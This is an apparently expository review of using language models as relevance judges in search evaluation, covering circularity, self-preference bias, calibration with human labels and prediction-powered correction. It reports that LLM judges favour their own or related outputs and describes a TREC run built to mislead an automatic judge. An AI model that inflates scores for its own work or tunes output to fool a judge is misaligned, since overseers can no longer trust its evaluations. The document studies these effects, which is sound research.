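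| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, not re-ranked | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| RankT5, a re-ranker trained on relevance labels | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
| FLAN-UL2, comparing passages in pairs | 0.734 | 0.928 | +0.194 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing passages in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Perfect order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |
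| Same, with the best and worst passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | +0.033 |
| Same, with the best two and worst two swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 | +0.070 |

Under human labels, the perfect order scores less than 1 because BM25 missed some of the relevant passages, but it still scores 0.145 higher than the Gemini-based ranker. When Gemini 1.5 Pro is the judge, the Gemini-based ranker scores 0.083 higher than the perfect order. In both years, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven re-rankers above the perfect order. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias in favour of rankers based on language models.

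The BM25 results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because BM25 contains no language model and its score still rose about as much as the re-rankers' scores did. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge raised BM25's score by 0.206 in 2019, compared with 0.185 to 0.214 for the seven re-rankers. In 2020, the increases were 0.236 for BM25 and 0.199 to 0.239 for the re-rankers. Every real system scored much higher with this judge, and only the rankings built from human labels gained little.

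The comparison with BM25 can't rule out a preference for rankings made by similar models, because NDCG can't exceed 1 and the re-rankers' scores could rise less than BM25's. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the gap between the Gemini-based ranker's score and a perfect score shrank by 79 percent on the 2019 data, but BM25's gap shrank by only 42 percent.

### The missing second assessor

The perfect order has an advantage under the human labels because those labels produced it. Any judge, model or human, who disagrees with the labels will score it lower. For example, if one assessor grades three documents 3, 2 and 0, another grades them 2, 3 and 0, and each sorts the documents by their own grades, each order will score lower under the other assessor's grades.

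| Order | Scored by assessor 1 | Scored by assessor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1's order | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Assessor 2's order | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Each assessor scores their own order higher, even though neither is biased. If a re-ranker happened to produce assessor 2's order, assessor 2 would place it above the "perfect" order from assessor 1's labels. To show that Gemini's reversal reflects a preference for model-based rankings, the experiment therefore needed a second human assessor who scored the same rankings and didn't reverse their order.

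Parry and colleagues came closest to supplying this control when they collected new human grades for the same 2019 queries. Orders built from those grades reached an NDCG at 10 of 0.76 to 0.81 when scored with the original labels, about level with the leading model-based rankers. So a human order has little or no lead over the best models when it is scored with another person's labels. Most of the perfect order's lead of 0.145 in the Gemini experiment could have come from scoring it with the same labels used to build it.

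These figures suggest roughly a tie, though, whereas the Gemini judge scored a ranker based on a related model well above the perfect human order. The new human labels also lowered most systems' scores and moved some rankers based on GPT-4o down several places, while Gemini's labels raised most scores. Disagreement between people may therefore explain why the perfect human order lost its lead, without fully explaining why it fell so far behind under Gemini.

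Parry and colleagues published their labels, so a direct test for bias would take little work. An experimenter could use those labels to score the perfect order and the seven re-rankers. If the re-rankers came out as far ahead as they did under Gemini's labels, the reversal would be no evidence of bias. If the perfect order stayed ahead, the case for bias would be much stronger.

### Whether the Gemini judges favoured Gemini

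The same data contain slight evidence of self-preference, which Balog and colleagues don't discuss separately. The next table shows how far the Gemini 1.5 Flash ranker led the best of the other six re-rankers under each set of labels.

| Source of the labels | Lead in 2019 | Lead in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 0.013 | −0.019 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.019 | 0.016 |
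| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.039 | 0.028 |

In 2020, two other re-rankers scored higher than the Gemini-based one on the human labels, but all three Gemini judges ranked it first. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model that had made the ranking, gave it the largest lead in both years. Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored it significantly higher than the FLAN-UL2 re-ranker in both years, while the human labels showed no significant difference.

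This comparison doesn't depend on the oracle rankings, so the lack of a second assessor matters less. But the differences are small, and only one of the rankers used Gemini. Google also developed the T5 and UL2 models behind the other six re-rankers, so the experiment can't show how a judge from another company would have ranked them.

### Trouble with small differences

The damaged oracle rankings were meant to test whether judges can detect small differences in quality. The perfect order and its five damaged versions form 15 pairs. The three larger Gemini judges each put three pairs in the wrong order in 2019 (tau 0.60) and one pair in 2020 (tau 0.87). Within each year, all three judges reversed the same pairs, and the two rankings in each reversed pair had human scores at most 0.026 apart.

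Balog and colleagues treat these reversals as clear failures because every difference was statistically significant under the human labels. That standard is too demanding because the swaps were designed to lower the human score on nearly every query, which made even an average difference of 0.005 significant. A second person who disagreed about a few of the swapped passages could have made the same errors.

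The comparison of two real systems is more worrying. Human labels put RankT5 ahead of a re-ranker based on FLAN-T5-XXL by 0.731 to 0.673, a highly significant difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels kept them in that order, at 0.916 and 0.881, but the difference was not significant. When a judge gives good systems scores close to the maximum, a significance test can miss a real improvement.

### Re-rankers as judges

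If grading and ranking are the same task, a re-ranker should work as a judge. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* with eight re-rankers from the monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families. Rank1 produces written reasoning before its judgment. Some of the models output "true" or "false", which the researchers used directly as a label. They also converted the models' scores into yes-or-no labels by choosing a cutoff.

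With the direct labels, the re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA in about 40 percent of comparisons of label agreement and about half of those of system order. For the 2022 queries, the middle-sized Rank1 model had a tau of 0.937 for ordering systems by mean average precision, compared with 0.905 for UMBRELA. This supports the view that the two tasks are the same in practice, although UMBRELA's labels agreed better with the assessors' for the 2019, 2021 and 2023 queries.

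Each re-ranker then judged nine rankings, one from BM25 alone and one from each of the eight re-rankers. The judges tended to score their own ranking highest and those from other models in their family next. For example, the 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA judge put its own ranking first and the 13-billion-parameter version's second, and the larger judge reversed that order.

When a re-ranker acts as the judge, its own ranking comes first almost entirely because of how the scores are calculated. The re-ranker sorts documents by score, and as a judge it accepts those above a cutoff on the same score, so every document it accepts comes before every document it rejects. Mean average precision rewards that order, so the ranking would score very high even if people found the results useless. This clearly demonstrates circularity, but it doesn't show that the model recognises its own work.

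The results for other rankings are more informative, because they depend on how much the models' scores agree. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges generally rated each other's families second and Rank1 much lower, sometimes close to BM25. Rank1 also scored below the others on human labels, but well above BM25. On the 2019 data, mean average precision was 0.402 for the smallest Rank1 model, 0.457 for the smaller RankLLaMA and 0.248 for BM25. Rank1's scores on human labels may be too low, because assessors had never graded many of the documents in its top ten.

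Meng and colleagues describe this as a bias of models that don't reason against those that do, but training could also explain it. All eight models learned from the same collection of search data, but Rank1 also learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 model. With only one reasoning family in the study, the effect of reasoning can't be separated from the effect of that training.

The BM25 results again did not suggest a general bias against keyword search. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges tended to overestimate BM25, while UMBRELA and the Rank1 judges scored it about the same as the human assessors did.

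### When every system uses the judge

Clarke and Dietz took the runs submitted to TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation and sorted each run's passages by UMBRELA's grades, leaving passages with equal grades in their original order. This consistently improved the runs under human labels, so a search team that tries UMBRELA as a re-ranker has a good reason to keep it.

After re-ranking, scores based on the same UMBRELA grades agreed less with human scoring. Among the top 60 systems, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63. The share of system pairs in opposite order under the two scoring methods rose from 8 to 18 percent, or from about 140 to about 320 of the 1,770 pairs.

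| Systems included after re-ranking | Tau between UMBRELA's order and the human order |
|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.49 |
| Best 10 | 0.38 |
| Best 5 | −0.40 |

The negative tau means that seven of the ten pairs among the best five systems were in opposite order. With so few pairs, that figure could easily change. Agreement among the best 20 systems was already weak without re-ranking, at 0.51, so circularity accounts for only a small part of the disagreement in that row.

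The inflated scores are the stronger evidence. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels. A developer who saw the UMBRELA scores would conclude that almost nothing was left to improve. The scores were also a poor basis for ranking these systems, because UMBRELA had already sorted their results as well as it could, leaving only small differences in which passages each system had retrieved.

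Re-ranking probably also lowered tau by making the systems more alike. All of them now put the same kinds of passages at the top, and any two judges disagree more often about how to order systems that are nearly equal. A second set of human labels would show how much of the drop comes from this.

The simulation is also a worst case, because it used the same grades for re-ranking and scoring. A team that ran its own copy of UMBRELA or used another model would match the judge less closely. However, Clarke and Dietz re-ranked every system's results this way. If only some teams used the judge to re-rank, they would gain an advantage over the rest, as in the precision example.

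The TREC 2024 run that came 5th under UMBRELA but 28th under the human assessors shows how large that advantage can be. Clarke's team designed it to test whether automatic evaluation could be misled. In another run, the team used a model to re-rank the track's baseline, which moved it from 9th to 4th under human grades and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA's. Ranking with a model can therefore improve results, but a model judge's score alone doesn't show whether a run is really better or just fits the judge closely.

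Teams can create circularity without meaning to. Dietz and colleagues point out that a system can absorb a judge's habits through its training data or through methods the two share. Clarke and Dietz expect model and human scores to agree less as developers build judges into their systems in more refined ways than the simulation did.

### Documents written by a model

Balog and colleagues ran the best direct test of whether relevance judges favour model-written documents, and found no preference. They sampled 4,000 query-passage pairs from the 2019 and 2020 data, with equal numbers for each human grade. The passages come from a collection made before AI writing tools became common. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote every passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions.

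The rewritten passages got slightly more low grades than the originals. The researchers also replaced the passages in the perfect order with their rewritten versions and scored that ranking again. NDCG changed from 0.883 to 0.868 in 2019 and from 0.818 to 0.825 in 2020, and neither change was significant. About as many RankT5 scores rose as fell, so RankT5 showed no preference for the rewritten passages either.

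The test assumes that rewriting left each passage's relevance unchanged, and for this the researchers relied on human checks from an earlier study that used the same rewriting method. If some rewritten passages lost a detail the query asked for, the lower grades they deserved could have hidden a small preference for the model's style. The test also covers only one judge and one rewriter from the same family.

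An earlier study that Balog and colleagues cite found that neural retrieval models tend to rank text written by language models above text written by people. A search engine could therefore promote such text even if the model judging its rankings is neutral, and researchers would need human labels to tell whether the promoted text was any better.

### Self-preference outside search

Most research on self-preference concerns answers, code or stories that the models wrote themselves. These contain more of a model's style than a ranking of other people's documents does, so the effect may differ in size for search rankings. The studies still show how to measure the effect and how much it varies.

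A judge that rates its own answers highly may have written better answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, removes this problem by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give the same answer. The table of the Gemini-based ranker's leads uses the same idea.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program can determine the correct verdict. They measured how often a judge model passed a requirement that an answer had failed, then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

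| Judge | Following instructions | Writing code | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

The medical column uses a majority vote of five models as its reference, because no program can check those answers. In the first column, only the Qwen and Gemma ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's ratio was very uncertain.

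GPT-5's verdicts on code were right 97 percent of the time, so its errors were rare overall despite its ratio of 20. It may have missed mistakes in its own code for the same reason that it made them, even without a preference for its own style. A judge and a ranker can similarly be misled by the same documents. The score is too high whether the cause is shared errors or a preference for style.

Judges favoured their own answers much more strongly when choosing between two answers than when grading one at a time. Pombal and colleagues suggest that comparing answers directly makes it easier for a judge to identify and favour its own. More reasoning didn't reduce this self-preference in their test on instructions.

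Other studies also found large differences between models:

- All the judges tested in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, favoured their own output. The effect was fairly strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fairly weak for GPT-4o. Within the Qwen family, nine of 12 pairings of different models also showed a preference.
- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than the other judges were.
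- Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's own model family.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse. This result is a reason to test a new flagship model before trusting it to judge its own rankings.

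The closest parallel to search is an experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Ten models chose sets of story constraints from a shared pool and then judged one another's choices. Like a ranking, a set of choices contains no text that the model wrote. When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and they still slightly favored other models' selections over their own after adjustment for quality and strictness.

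A bias returned when selections were labelled, with judges raising the scores of those labelled as their own and lowering the scores of those labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. A judge that compares search rankings should therefore not see which system produced them. However, hiding the names can't remove shared mistakes, which affect the grades even when the judge doesn't know whose results it is reading.

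### Whether a judge from another family is enough

A judge from a different model family avoids the most direct circularity, a model scoring its own ranking, but it may not be independent of the ranking system. Dietz and colleagues list reserving a model family for evaluation as one precaution, and warn that the bias may persist because models' training data overlap. They also describe a workplace coaching service that found that self-preference was inflating its scores. The service now uses separate models for writing and scoring, and calibrates the scores against human labels.

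Models from different families tend to judge alike. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) cites research in which model assessors often agreed more with each other than with people. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports the same pattern in essay scoring, by a wide margin. In search, for example, the monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges each rated the other's family second.

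When two models agree, a ranker based on one may score well under the other's labels for reasons that human assessors wouldn't accept. Agreement doesn't prove that the models share an error, though, because two good judges should also agree.

A ranker can also be closely related to a judge without sharing its name. Rank1 learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, so a DeepSeek judge wouldn't be fully independent of it. A team that wants an independent judge has to check which models produced the ranker's training labels as well as which model orders the results.

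A panel of judges from several families reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it, as Pombal and colleagues found with five families. Dietz and colleagues suggest leaving out the vote of any judge related to the system under evaluation. If each system loses a different judge, though, some systems will face a stricter panel than others. Using different panels also conflicts with Balog and colleagues' advice to evaluate every system with the same judge, prompt and settings. Removing every judge related to any of the systems follows both recommendations, if enough judges remain.

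If no unrelated judge is available, the experimenter can at least estimate self-preference by having each model judge both rankings. Suppose models A and B each produce a ranking and score both:

| Judge | Score for A's ranking | Score for B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Model B | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A puts its own ranking ahead by 0.06, and B puts its own ahead by 0.02. If neither model favoured its own ranking and both used the scale in the same way, A's ranking would have the same lead under both judges. Instead, its lead is 0.06 when A judges and −0.02 when B judges. The difference of 0.08 is the two models' combined self-preference, and it doesn't depend on which ranking is actually better. The test can't detect a preference that A and B share, such as one for passages that both wrongly rate as relevant, so finding a shared preference requires human labels.

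## Checking and correcting a model judge with human labels

An experimenter can't predict from published results how a judge will behave on a new search engine. GPT-4o with UMBRELA's prompt, for example, was too strict on one year's TREC queries and too generous on the next year's. The experimenter therefore needs some gold labels, which are trusted human labels, ideally from the person who had the information need. The experimenter can use a few hundred of them to choose a prompt, and a separate random sample to correct the scores the judge produces.

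### Choosing what people should label

Most of Bing's gold labels come from searchers, who label results at about the time they search and with the whole results page in view. Thomas and colleagues prefer collecting a few labels for each of many queries to collecting many labels for each of a few queries. One reason to do this is that a judge that misreads a query will probably make the same mistake on several of its documents. Suppose the judge's errors on documents for the same query have a correlation of 0.2, and a team collects 600 labels. By the formula for effective votes, two labels for each of 300 queries are equivalent to 500 independent labels, but 20 labels for each of 30 queries are equivalent to only 125.

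The human-labeled sample should cover every system under test, including documents that only one system returned, because errors on those documents can change how the systems rank. It should also cover every grade. A random sample of a pool contains few relevant documents, so it makes sense to sample the rarer grades more heavily and then weight the results to match the whole pool.

Leaving out the weights can make a judge look better than it is. In an invented example, a judge marks 2,000 documents in a pool as relevant and 8,000 as not relevant. People label 200 from each group and find 140 relevant documents in the first and 10 in the second. Without weights, the judge seems to have found 140 of 150 relevant documents, or 93 percent. But each label in the first group represents 10 documents and each label in the second represents 40, so the pool has about 1,400 + 400 = 1,800 relevant documents,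 and the judge found about 78 percent of them.

Bing also samples by language, recency, authority and topic. This mix shows where a judge has trouble, though it doesn't match ordinary search traffic. Thomas and colleagues had to build harder gold sets over time, because better judges got nearly all the easy cases right.

### Picking a prompt on one half and testing it on the other

The prompt that scores best on a gold sample is usually a little worse than its score suggests. If 42 prompts are equally good, and each measured kappa has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest kappa will be about 0.04 too high on average. To get a fair score, the experimenter has to test the chosen prompt on labels that were not used to choose it.

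Thomas and colleagues ran 1,000 split-half trials on 3,000 TREC-Robust documents. The prompt paraphrase that did best on one half beat the original prompt on the other half in 989 trials. When they chose among the 32 prompt templates instead, the one with description, narrative and aspects came first in 829 trials, and the same template without the description came first in 139.

These results are weak evidence about new topics, because the researchers split the documents and not the topics. The sample had an average of 12 documents for each of the 250 topics. A random split puts all 12 in the same half only about once in 2,000 times, so nearly every topic appeared in both halves. A wording that happened to suit those topics would have done best in both. The test also used the same assessors, collection and model throughout, and it measured kappa, so it can't show whether the chosen wording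 would produce fair grades for a new kind of search engine. For the LLMJudge team that kept the lower of two grades, that rule worked best on practice data but did worse than a single prompt on new queries.

A better split puts all of a query's labeled documents in the same half. To test how well the judge handles new systems, the experimenter can set aside the documents that only one system returned, choose the prompt using the rest, and measure the judge's errors on the documents set aside, repeating this for each system.

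Splitting an old public collection can't rule out memorisation, because the model may have been trained on both halves. Dietz and colleagues recommend collecting human labels on fresh topics and checking whether the model's agreement with them drops. They also suggest that a trusted organisation keep some topics hidden.

### Correcting an average score

Even a well-chosen judge has some bias. Prediction-powered inference corrects the average score without changing the individual grades. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024) applied the method to search rankings in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.*

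The judge grades one system's results for *N* queries, and people grade the results for a random *n* of them. Let *Û<sub>i</sub>* be the system's score on query *i* from the model's labels, and *U<sub>i</sub>* its score from human labels. The corrected average is

$$\hat U_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat U_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(U_i - \hat U_i\right)$$

The first term is the model's average over everything. The second is the average difference between human and model scores on the sample. If the judge scores 0.1 too high on average, the second term will be about −0.1, so the bias cancels whatever its cause. The variance also has two parts:

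$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{difference}}}{n}$$

Here σ²<sub>model</sub> is the variance of the model-based scores across queries, and σ²<sub>difference</sub> is the variance of the human-minus-model differences. A 95 percent interval is the corrected average plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this sum.

In an invented example, a judge scores a system on 2,000 queries, and the mean precision is 0.70. On a random sample of 100 of these queries, the mean is 0.60 from human labels and 0.72 from the judge's. The judge's mean is 0.12 too high on the sample, so subtracting 0.12 from 0.70 gives a corrected precision of 0.58. This is lower than the human mean because the sample was slightly easier than the full set, with a judge's mean of 0.72 compared with 0.70.

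Suppose the human scores and the judge's scores both have a standard deviation of 0.25 across queries. The 100 human scores alone then give an interval of ±0.049. The corrected interval depends on how much the human score minus the judge's score varies from query to query.

| Standard deviation of the differences | Corrected interval |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | ±0.022 |
| 0.20 | ±0.041 |
| 0.30 | ±0.060 |

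A judge that always scores 0.12 too high is easy to correct. But if its scores are far too high on some queries and too low on others, using the judge can make the interval wider than it would be without it.

A weight on the model's scores prevents this. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, gives the weighted version:

$$\hat U_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat U_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(U_i - \lambda\hat U_i\right)$$

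With λ = 1 this is the earlier formula, and with λ = 0 it is the plain human average. If *N* is much larger than *n*, the best λ gives an estimate whose variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the human average, where ρ is the correlation between human and model scores across queries. A correlation of 0.6 cuts the standard error by 20 percent, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by 56 percent. The gain depends on how well the judge's scores separate queries with good rankings from queries with poor ones, and judges are fairly weak at this. GPT-4's ordering of the TREC-Robust queries by difficulty had a tau of about 0.43 with the assessors' ordering. For normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62, so a realistic reduction in standard error is about a fifth.

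The guarantee holds only if the labelled queries are a random sample of the queries that the score describes, or if the experimenter weights them as in the pool example. They shouldn't be the queries used to pick the prompt, because the chosen prompt will look less biased on those than it is. People must also grade every document that affects the score. Precision at 10 needs ten grades per query for each system, or fewer when systems return the same documents. Recall and NDCG also need grades for good documents that the system missed. The retrieval tests so far used precision and DCG, which don't need those extra grades.

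### Results for retrieval measures

Oosterhuis and colleagues estimated BM25's DCG@10 with labels from Flan-UL2, an older open model from Google. They repeated each experiment 500 times and counted how often the 95 percent interval contained the true score. The table gives the number of human-labelled queries each method needed before its intervals contained the true score at least 95 percent of the time.

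| Method | Deep Learning data | TREC-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | At least 40 | About 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Fewer than 20 | Fewer than 40 |
| Conformal risk control | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 50 |

Prediction-powered inference improved reliability but did not narrow the intervals, which were wider than the human-only ones on the Deep Learning data and about as wide on TREC-Robust. Conformal risk control gave the narrowest intervals. It shifts the judge's grade probabilities up for an optimistic score and down for a pessimistic one, and uses the human labels to set the shifts large enough that the interval contains the human score often enough. It can also give an interval for a single query, which helps a team decide which results a person should read. These intervals tended to be wide where the judge predicted good results and narrow where it predicted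 poor ones.

The researchers also deliberately corrupted the model's labels. Both methods' intervals still contained the true score at least 95 percent of the time on average, but they became wider than the human-only intervals once the labels were worse than uninformative.

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) tested the weighted correction on Amazon's public collection of shopping queries. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error of precision at 4 was 4.45 percentage points. In one table, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, but another table gives 4.45 for the same setup, which would mean no improvement.

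Even the better figure is a small gain for the $946 that Sonnet's labels cost. People could have achieved the same reduction by labelling about 18 more queries, or 72 products, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. Divekar and Majumder found that 3,000 model-labelled queries, which would cost roughly $47, worked about as well as 60,000, and they advise spending any further money on human labels.

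PRECISE calculates the judge's expected precision by summing over every combination of relevant and non-relevant results, of which there are 16 for a list of four. Taking the mean of the four relevance probabilities is simpler and gives the same number.

### A separate correction for each system

Applying the same correction to every system shifts all their scores equally, so it cannot change their order or the gaps between them. Data from Oosterhuis and colleagues show how much the bias can differ between rankings. They used DCG at 10 to score four rankings of BM25's top 100 results on the Deep Learning data.

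| Ranking | Human labels | Model's labels | Human minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 3.16 | 6.86 | −3.70 |
| BM25 | 8.25 | 12.93 | −4.68 |
| Sorted by the model's labels | 12.81 | 23.73 | −10.92 |
| Sorted by the human labels | 19.00 | 17.44 | +1.56 |

If an experimenter measured the bias on BM25 alone and subtracted it from the third ranking's score, the corrected score would be 23.73 − 4.68 = 19.05. The true score is 12.81, and even the best possible order of these documents scores slightly below 19.05 under the human labels. The third ranking is an extreme case of circularity, but rankers that only resemble the judge could cause a smaller error of the same kind.

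A separate correction keeps even a circular judge from biasing the average, but the judge's scores add very little. If a system has sorted its results by the judge's grades, the judge gives it almost the same near-perfect NDCG on every query. Those scores can't show which queries went well, so their best weight is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human sample.

To compare systems A and B, the experimenter should replace *U<sub>i</sub>* and *Û<sub>i</sub>* in the formula with the difference between the systems' scores on each query. An error on a document that both systems return in the same position then cancels, and the interval applies to the difference between the systems.

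Divekar and Majumder corrected the model's scores separately for three versions of a shopping search engine in India. One version used shoppers' queries as typed. In the other two, a language model first rewrote queries that mixed Hindi and English, and one of these kept Indian product terms such as "kurti". People labelled results for 100 queries in two hours, and Claude 3 Sonnet labelled results for 8,400 more queries. The table shows precision at 4 under a strict definition of relevance. The paper disguises the baseline for its percentages, so only the differences between them are informative.

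| Source of the labels | Original queries | Rewritten | Rewritten, Indian terms kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 100 queries | 61.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Model alone, yes or no | 82.0 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| Model, corrected | 55.3 | 60.3 | 59.4 |

The corrected scores ranked the simpler rewriting first, and in a live experiment daily sales rose by 4.1 percent with that version and by 1.7 percent with the other. This is weaker evidence for the correction than it seems, because the simpler version was already ahead on the 100 human-labelled queries. For the top one and top two results, and under a looser definition of relevance, the corrected scores put the other version ahead by 0.1 or 0.2 points. The paper gives no intervals for these gaps, which may well be too small to be meaningful.

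### Sending uncertain documents to people

Correcting an average leaves the wrong grades in the data. A team that wants better labels can instead have people grade the documents the judge is least sure about. For a yes-or-no judgment, these are the documents whose probability of relevance is closest to 0.5. On a longer scale, they are the ones with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely grades.

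In *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities from Llama-3.1-70B with the share of documents that assessors had called relevant on four TREC collections. The two often differed widely, which makes the raw probabilities a poor guide to which documents people should check. If only 5 percent of the documents with a probability of 0.5 are relevant, people who check them will waste time on easy cases, while the hard cases could be at 0.9 if half of the documents there are relevant.

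Their method, LARA, learns the true rates as people work. It sends people the document whose label is most uncertain, updates a simple statistical model that corrects the judge's probabilities, and repeats. At the end, it uses the corrected probabilities to label the documents that nobody read. The table gives tau between the resulting order of systems and the order from the complete human judgments. For TREC-8, one label in 32 is about 2,700 labels.

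| Method | TREC-8, 1 in 32 | TREC-8, 1 in 8 | TREC-COVID, 1 in 32 | TREC-COVID, 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People grade the top of each run, no model | 0.790 | 0.913 | 0.818 | 0.911 |
| People grade random documents, model grades the rest | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.949 | 0.954 |
| People grade the least certain, model grades the rest | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.949 | 0.961 |
| LARA | 0.889 | 0.925 | 0.955 | 0.965 |

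Human labels helped much more on TREC-8, where the model alone was weak, with a tau of 0.788, than on TREC-COVID, where its tau was 0.950. On TREC-8, the model alone placed one of the 131 systems 99 places from its proper rank. LARA reduced the largest such error to 36 places with one label in 32.

Most of LARA's lead on TREC-8 probably comes from correcting the model's probabilities for the unread documents, since choosing documents by raw uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random. The experiment didn't test this directly, because no method combined random choice with corrected probabilities. A better prompt also improved results on TREC-8 as much as thousands of labels did. With a prompt based on Bing's, tau for the model alone rose from 0.788 to 0.871 on TREC-8 but fell from 0.950 to 0.929 on TREC-COVID, which is another reason to test prompts on the collection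 being judged.

Before using a judge's confidence to choose which documents people label, an experimenter should use a random sample of human labels to check whether the judge makes more errors when it is less confident. In the invented example below, two judges each make 80 errors on 400 documents.

| Judge's confidence | Documents | Errors, judge A | Errors, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 40 | 21 |
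| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 24 | 20 |
| Above 0.9 | 200 | 16 | 39 |

If people regrade the quarter of each judge's labels that it is least certain about, they will fix half of judge A's errors but only 26 percent of judge B's, about the same share as if they regraded a random quarter. The small models in the 2026 study of overrating resembled judge B, because their confidence was nearly the same whether they were right or wrong to accept a passage.

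A judge that can't report probabilities can state its confidence in words. Divekar and Majumder had Claude choose from six phrases, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain", and converted the phrases to numbers. Most of the relevant products scored at least 0.5, and most of the irrelevant ones scored at most 0.4. This shows that the scores separate the two groups, but not that they are well calibrated, as Divekar and Majumder claim. For a score of 0.8 to be calibrated, about 80 percent of the products that receive it must be relevant.

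Human labels for only the documents with uncertain grades can't be used to correct an average, because the judge's errors on hard documents don't represent its errors in general. People should also keep grading a random sample of the documents with confident grades, where a shared mistake could otherwise go unnoticed.

### Guidelines for valid use

Dietz and colleagues accept model judgments in a research paper under three conditions. Researchers must have recently validated the judge against real users' judgments and must report several measures. They must show that the judge didn't influence the systems under test. They must also measure and discuss its likely biases.

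The second condition is the hardest to meet. UMBRELA improves a ranking when a team uses it as a re-ranker, so teams have good reason to build it into their systems. A team that does so needs a different judge or human labels for the evaluation. Dietz and colleagues also advise organisers of shared evaluations to keep the judge's identity and prompt secret, so that nobody can tune a system to them. Organisers can still publish the prompt after teams have submitted their runs.

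A team must repeat the validation whenever the model changes, and providers sometimes update or retire a model without notice. A correction measured on one judge could make another judge's scores worse, because the two may err in opposite directions. Saha and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B accepted too many articles, while two OpenAI models rejected too many relevant ones. Bing regularly regrades a fixed set of queries and expects the grades to stay the same from day to day, so a sudden shift suggests that the judge has changed. The team still needs fresh human labels, because a judge that hasn't changed can still grade new queries poorly. After a model update, the team should also regrade older systems before comparing them with new ones.

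Balog and colleagues ask whether a study's conclusions would change with a stronger or weaker judge, and note that researchers have hardly tested this for systems of similar quality. To check, an experimenter can repeat the evaluation with a second model and report whether the same system scores best.

Human checks can also fail, because people who see a model's label first tend to agree with it, as results from the hybrid conditions at TREC 2024 suggested. Dietz and colleagues propose adding deliberately wrong labels to the ones assessors review and rewarding assessors who catch them. If an assessor misses most of the wrong labels, their agreement with the judge is not evidence that the judge is right.

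They also want researchers to report agreement on individual labels alongside tau, citing a study of chatbots in which measures that correlated perfectly across systems correlated at only 0.12 to 0.61 on individual answers. Low label agreement shouldn't disqualify a judge that only has to order systems, but it is a reason not to trust the order once a different kind of system is added.

### What a report should state

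Another team should be able to repeat the evaluation and see how much to trust it. The entries below are invented and continue the earlier example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, reasoning and sampling settings, dates of the calls |
| Prompts | Full text of all five variants, the rubric, and the rule for unreadable output (12 documents left ungraded) |
| Measure | Precision at 10, grades of 2 and above count as relevant |
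| Links to the systems | The judge's family supplied no ranker and no training labels |
| Spread over variants | System A's uncorrected precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.73, and A beat B under four of five variants |
| Agreement with people | 1,000 documents from 100 random queries, two assessors, kappa 0.48 with the judge and 0.55 with each other |
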